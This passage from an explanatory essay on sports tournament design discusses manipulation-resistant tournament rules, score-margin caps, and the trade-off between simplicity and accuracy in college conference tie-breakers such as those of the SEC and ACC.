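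Ding, Li and Wang (2026), in *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?*, study the factor by which a pair of teams can raise its chances of winning by fixing their game. Going from 2/3 to 1 is a factor of 3/2, so no rule can guarantee a smaller factor. They prove that Randomized Death Match guarantees 3/2. It repeatedly picks two of the remaining teams at random and eliminates the one that lost their game. A random knockout has no such limit, because a fix can give a chance of winning to a pair that had none.

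Researchers also consider teams that care more about their own chances than their partner's. In the cycle, if each team has a 1/3 chance of winning, a team that throws a game to its partner loses that chance, while the pair's combined chance rises by 1/3. No rule can keep the pair's gain below the team's loss in every case. The best earlier rule was proven to limit the gain to 11 times the loss, and Ding and colleagues have reduced that limit to twice the loss.

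These rules draw the champion at random after a full round robin, so a team with several defeats can take the title from a team with one, which few leagues would accept. If an undefeated team is no longer guaranteed the title, a rule can eliminate the gain, except with three teams, but the results are absurd. With four teams, the rule that Altman and colleagues construct uses one team's games against two others. If that team loses both, the fourth team wins the title, even if it lost every game. Schneider and colleagues offer more practical suggestions, such as publishing knockout brackets as late as possible and punishing match-fixing heavily.

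Tie-breakers that use scores give teams a different incentive, to keep scoring after the game is won. A cap on the margin limits this, but Feldman notes that a low cap throws away useful evidence and a high one encourages teams to run up the score. Feldman recommends testing the cap separately for each sport. Ratings based only on wins and losses can tempt teams to avoid risky opponents. The incentive to run up the score also depends on where the scoring margin comes in the list of tie-breakers. It is the SEC's fifth step and rarely applies, so a team has little reason to play for it.

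### Simplicity against accuracy

Feldman's review of college rankings lists 25 qualities that a ranking system might have, in four groups: trust and openness, mathematical soundness, practicality, and fairness. Some of these qualities conflict. A simple method is easier for coaches and fans to check, but each correction for a real problem, such as weak opponents or home advantage, makes it harder to follow. Feldman doesn't weight the qualities, so the list isn't enough to choose a tie-breaker, but it is useful for comparing the ones that conferences use.

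| Tie-breaker | Can fans work it out? | Do games between other teams affect it? | Does a bigger win help? | Can it end in another tie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head | Yes | Only by changing who is tied | No | Yes |
| Record against common opponents | Yes | Only by changing who is tied | No | Yes |
| Best-placed common opponent | Yes | Yes, through the standings | No | Yes |
| Opponents' winning percentage | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
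| SEC scoring margin | Yes, with enough arithmetic | Yes, through opponents' averages | Yes, up to a cap | Hardly ever |
| SportSource ranking | No | Probably | Not public | Hardly ever |
| Drawing lots | Yes | No | No | No |

What counts as accurate depends on what the ranking is for. Feldman separates four tasks: predicting future games, judging the season just played, choosing teams for a championship, and seeding them. After Alabama missed the four-team playoff in 2022, its coach, Nick Saban, argued that bookmakers would have favored it against three of the four teams chosen. The bookmakers' view is good evidence for a prediction, but it doesn't show that Alabama had a better season than those three teams. According to Feldman, the NCAA's basketball committee relies more on results when it selects teams and more on predictive ratings when it seeds them.

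The same distinction applies to conference tie-breakers. A conference title rewards the season just played, so head-to-head results and records against common opponents are good ways to break a tie for it. A rating is more suitable for choosing the team most likely to do well in the playoff. The ACC's 2026 rules use one procedure for both purposes, which is one reason people judge them so differently.

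Extra criteria don't always change the outcome, as college hockey's committees found when they compared PairWise with the rating alone. In such a case, simplicity is a good reason to prefer the rating, provided its formula is public.

Feldman also warns against false precision. A rating can separate two teams by a fraction of a point when the uncertainty in the data is much larger than the gap, which makes the table look more decisive than the evidence is. Feldman suggests changing single results, weights or caps to see whether close decisions still hold. An outsider can do this with every step on the SEC's list, but nobody outside SportSource can do it with the ranking that the ACC now uses second.

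Simplicity should probably count for more in a tie-breaker than in a full ranking. The teams have equal records, so choosing the slightly weaker one does less harm, and supporters will lose trust in a rule they can't follow just when they are paying most attention. This argument is weaker in college football than in a complete round robin, because teams with equal league records may have faced very different opponents, and the gap between them can be as large as the one between a 10–2 team and a 7–5 team.
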